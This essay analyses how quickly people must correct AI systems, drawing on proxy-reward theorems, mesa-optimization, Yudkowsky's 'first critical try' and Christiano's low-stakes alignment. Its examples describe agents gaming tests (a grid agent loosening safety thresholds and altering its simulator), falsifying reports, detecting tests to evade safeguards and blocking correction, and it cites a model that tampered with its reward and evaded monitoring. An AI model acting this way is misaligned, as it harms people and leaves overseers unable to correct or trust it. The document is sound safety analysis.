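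The main example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both scores improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The operators could patch the reward against this trick, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

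Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They compare its results with two baselines. One is the best that an agent can do with no information about its environment or about people's wishes. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result when a supremely capable agent maximizes an arbitrary reward. It rearranges the world to suit that reward, and almost nothing people value survives. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold V between the two baselines.

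Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information about people's true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) · D(V, ε)

Here ε is the value of the arbitrary-reward baseline plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε:

D(V, ε) = V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))

D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, because an objective needs more information to pick them out. The p stands for the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance that a capable agent can bring it about if it tries, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The designer does not know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank many of them. If only one in a thousand turns out to be attainable, the objective has to rank about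 a thousand.

With V at 0.5, ε at 0.001 and p at one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A large company could supply that much. The paper's informal estimate for a coding agent is far higher, at terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. With V at 0.5, D reaches one terabyte only if ε is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable if an outcome is a complete record of what the agent will observe, since nearly all possible records are meaningless noise. But the conclusion then depends heavily on how the model describes outcomes.

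### Why the bound may overstate the problem

The theorem depends on two independence assumptions. The first is that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help an agent predict the value of any other. An agent that learned the shop's staff want to keep the order records for March, for example, could infer nothing about the records for April. Real models generalize far better than that, though not perfectly.

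Theorem 2 allows some generalization by sorting outcomes into groups that each share a single value, while different groups remain independent. The minimum has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this grouping helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

If they are not, generalization helps enormously. Suppose a group contains 1,000 equally good outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is

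1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The multiplier 1/p then falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't indicate where.

The second assumption is that what the agent can bring about is unrelated to what people want. But people have built much of their environment to suit themselves, so an agent can learn something about their wishes from how things already are. A shop that pays for three backups of its order records evidently wants to keep them. The theorem therefore supports only the claim that nobody can write a safe fixed objective for a sufficiently capable agent if people's wishes are as patternless as the model assumes. It does not measure how much information a real objective would take.

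Theorem 3 offers a way out, which is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. Instead of simply maximizing the proxy, the agent maximizes

λ · expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the harmless policies

where the harmless policies are the best ones available without any information. A small λ keeps the agent close to them. If some of those policies are truly better than others, a well-chosen proxy can then beat the first baseline even if it contains very little information. Stopping training early or keeping a search budget small has a similar effect. But the theorem promises only some improvement, which could be too small to be worth the cost of running the agent.

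Marklund and colleagues also suggest giving up the third premise of the search argument by letting the agent keep learning what people want. The designer could comment on its behaviour, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could infer people's wishes from its surroundings. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. If a single plan causes the whole loss, comments on the agent's behaviour arrive too late, so before acting the agent would have to learn enough from its questions and inferences to avoid that loss.

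### When the search happens inside the model

The search described so far is visible because a harness stores and scores the drafts. But gradient descent favours weights that score well, and a network might score well by comparing options internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and warns that its goal may differ from the objective developers used to train it.

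A harness can't pause a search inside the network or keep the rejected options for a person to inspect. Revising the objective may not change the model's own goal either. On AXRP, Christiano described a network that wants as many paper clips as possible. It would do well in training so that developers would make future networks resemble it, and they couldn't detect its goal from its good scores. He called this radically more speculative than a model that simply wants high scores.

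The theorems of Marklund and colleagues do not settle which speed sets the limit, because they describe an agent that explicitly maximizes its proxy. Most models stop learning before release and then run with frozen weights. The paper leaves for future work whether such a model behaves as if it were maximizing something. A frozen model inside a harness that keeps the highest-scoring draft is closer to the agent in the theorems than the same model is when it answers directly.

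### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, makes the strongest version of the claim that correction must come beforehand. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that alignment must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time developers run a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but he argues that nobody would survive to learn from a serious failure of this one.

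Yudkowsky argues that training cannot remove this difficulty because developers can't let a system attempt lethal acts and then penalise it for them. They have to train it where failure is survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where failure would be lethal. Some problems may also appear only once a system is intelligent enough to have new options, such as deliberately behaving well to deceive its developers. He does not think the task is impossible in principle, and expects that with unlimited retries people would work out what to do within a hundred years.

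His argument concerns how capable a system is, not how fast it searches. It still applies to search, because a sufficiently capable agent might need only one plan to do irreparable harm. Reading plans quickly would then help a human reviewer only if the reviewer could also recognise the dangerous one.

The natural reply is to make each system only slightly more capable than the last, so that developers can learn from small failures before they face large ones. Christiano expects progress to be fairly continuous, with years between the first economically important AI systems and the most extreme changes. He also doubts that every misaligned system would hide its faults to seize power later. Some might aim only for good evaluations and cheat in small ways to get them, which would give researchers failures to study. He concedes that people may explain these failures away, for instance by pointing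 out that they have already fixed that particular problem.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes how much the early stages teach. It describes an inventor who has studied steam-powered water pumps and now has to build a steam-driven vehicle, knowing that a mistake will be fatal. The inventor has never heard of brakes, and no amount of experience with pumps would reveal that they were missing, because a pump doesn't need them.

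The disagreement turns partly on how safeguards combine. Suppose developers have six safeguards that worked on weaker systems, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of working on the first dangerous one. If safety requires all six, the chance of success is

(2/3)⁶ ≈ 9%

If any one of them is enough, it is

1 − (1/3)⁶ ≈ 99.9%

The inventor is in the first position, since good steering does not make up for missing brakes. Bowman's bumpers are meant to put developers in the second, where a dangerous model has to get past every test. But the safeguards may not be independent. If there is a 10% chance that the new system can recognise tests, and that ability would defeat all six safeguards, the chance of success can't exceed 90%, however many similar ones the developers add.

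Gradually raising the stakes is still much better than giving an untested system great power at once. But it works badly against an agent that can tell when it has a real opportunity to misbehave and behaves well until then.

### The loss before the next effective correction

The fourth argument is that no single speed sets the limit. It is a reconstruction that extends an idea in Christiano's *Low stakes alignment*, where the central quantity is the total damage AI systems can do before retraining.

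1. A system can cause a loss through training, deployed action, search or a combination of them.
2. Correction cannot prevent the loss that occurs before the next effective correction.
3. The size of that loss depends on what the system can affect and on how long the correction takes to work, not on the speed of any process alone.
4. Therefore people should find where the possible loss is greatest, and reduce either the loss or the delay there.

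A sceptic could object that this only restates the question. Of course people can't prevent what happens before they act, and the answer "fast enough" is little help to someone asking how fast correction must be.

Suppose the online shop and its supplier identify three possible losses. If training goes wrong between two checks, rolling back wastes £3,000 of computing. If the live agent grants improper refunds, the loss could reach £2,000, because refunds are limited to £500 a day and the problem would take four days to notice. If a search settles on a plan to delete the order records, the agent can do that with one command, at a cost of £50,000. The shop and its supplier should address the search first, even though refunds come up every day, because better monitoring of refunds would save £2,000 at most.

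If the shop moves a complete backup beyond the agent's reach, restoring the records will cost £1,000. Training then becomes the largest risk, and the next hour is best spent on more frequent checks there, even though the speed of search hasn't changed. The limit therefore depends on the safeguards around a system as well as on the system itself, and none of the arguments for a single speed allows for that.

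The argument is less useful for estimating the size of the losses, because people have to know what the agent might damage, and they may overlook the same things they left out of its objective. If the shop never thought about its customers' privacy, both the objective and the estimate will omit it. Hard limits such as a cap on refunds partly solve this problem, but that cap limits only financial losses.

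Comparing the stages also requires choosing between the worst loss and the average loss. For a very capable agent with broad access, the worst loss may be enormous at every stage, in which case it wouldn't help distinguish them. Calculating an average requires probabilities, and nobody has good estimates for failures that have never happened. It therefore makes sense to use the average for frequent, reversible losses and the worst case for irreversible ones.

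Corrections also have to be effective. In Christiano's world of tiny changes, people might correct something every day without ever addressing the cause. A company that counts its corrections, or measures the time between them, could therefore conclude that it was keeping up while the possible loss kept growing.

With these limits, the fourth argument is the most defensible. Its conclusion matches that of the first when the greatest danger is a fault that will reach every copy of a model, that of the second when errors are small and accumulate slowly, and that of the third when one plan can do most of the damage.

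### A system that does not resist correction

All four arguments also depend on the premise that the system does not obstruct revision. Christiano uses the example of an AI that manages a warehouse to explain how training could undermine this premise. Delivery reports go back to a data centre, where they become training data. Suppose the AI falsifies some reports to make its work look better. People discover this, correct the reports and add the episode to the training data as an example of bad behaviour.

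The AI may learn from the example to concentrate on deliveries, or it may learn to stop people from recording any further falsified reports. Both conclusions fit the data. If it learns the second, a correction meant to make the AI more honest has given it a reason to block the next correction.

Each argument fails in its own way if this happens. Halting a training run achieves little if the model conceals what it has learned, because the engineers will resume training without repairing anything. In deployment, Christiano's low-stakes condition requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources from people. In a search, a plan that includes disabling the reviewer may score higher than one that does not, and an agent that learns people's wishes as it goes could choose its questions to get convenient answers. For the fourth argument, obstruction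 lengthens the delay. If people attempt a correction every d days and the system independently blocks each attempt with probability b, the average wait for a successful one is

d / (1 − b)

If an AI system blocks nine out of ten attempts to correct it, weekly attempts produce one effective correction every ten weeks on average. If it blocks every attempt, no correction takes effect, however often people try.

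Revising the objective does not by itself make this premise true. An agent that optimizes only for its present score has a reason to prevent a change that would lower that score, and the reason is strongest when the old objective was badly wrong. People can make obstruction harder by keeping the off switch, the logs and the training data where the agent cannot access them. They can also reward the agent for accepting correction, although the warehouse example shows that such training could teach it the wrong lesson.

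The evidence on current models is mixed. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself. Bowman cites several experiments in which standard training methods, used in particular ways, produced models that tried to subvert human control. He expects that no model of roughly human ability could evade half a dozen good bumpers at once. He is not as confident about systems that reason much better than people, which might get around the tests in ways no human tester would have thought of.

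### Facts that would decide between the arguments

It is unclear how often deployed models do serious harm in ways that no test during training revealed. Developers could measure this by recording, for each incident, whether an earlier checkpoint had shown the same behaviour and whether anyone had tested for it. If earlier checkpoints had shown the behaviour in most incidents, training would deserve most of the attention. If most incidents arose from new tools, long searches or accumulated notes, correcting the weights would leave much of the danger in place.

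The case for concentrating on search depends partly on how much damage a single plan can do with the permissions that agents actually hold. An organisation can assess this without knowing a model's goals by listing what each password gives access to and what it would cost to restore. The case is strong where one command can destroy something irreplaceable, but weak where every large change takes many separate steps that people understand.

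The bound on a safe objective raises the question of how well a model can predict people's judgements of unfamiliar outcomes from their judgements of familiar ones, especially when the model has selected the unfamiliar outcomes because they score well. Accurate predictions in that case would suggest that Marklund and colleagues' assumptions are too pessimistic, and that people could set an adequate objective before a search begins.

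The time available for correction also matters. A commenter on *The Problem*, a post that presents AI as an extreme danger, estimates that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human systems before those systems became clearly superintelligent. This is one person's estimate, but the length of that period is one thing that separates Yudkowsky's argument from the reply about rising stakes. Three years would allow many rounds of finding and repairing faults, whereas a few weeks might not be enough for one.

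The hardest fact to establish is whether systems will first resist correction clumsily, while people can still catch them, or only once they can succeed. Clumsy early attempts would give developers examples to study and a reason to slow down. If capable systems resist only when they can succeed, developers couldn't tell from a long record of accepted corrections whether a system was safe or waiting for a chance to resist.
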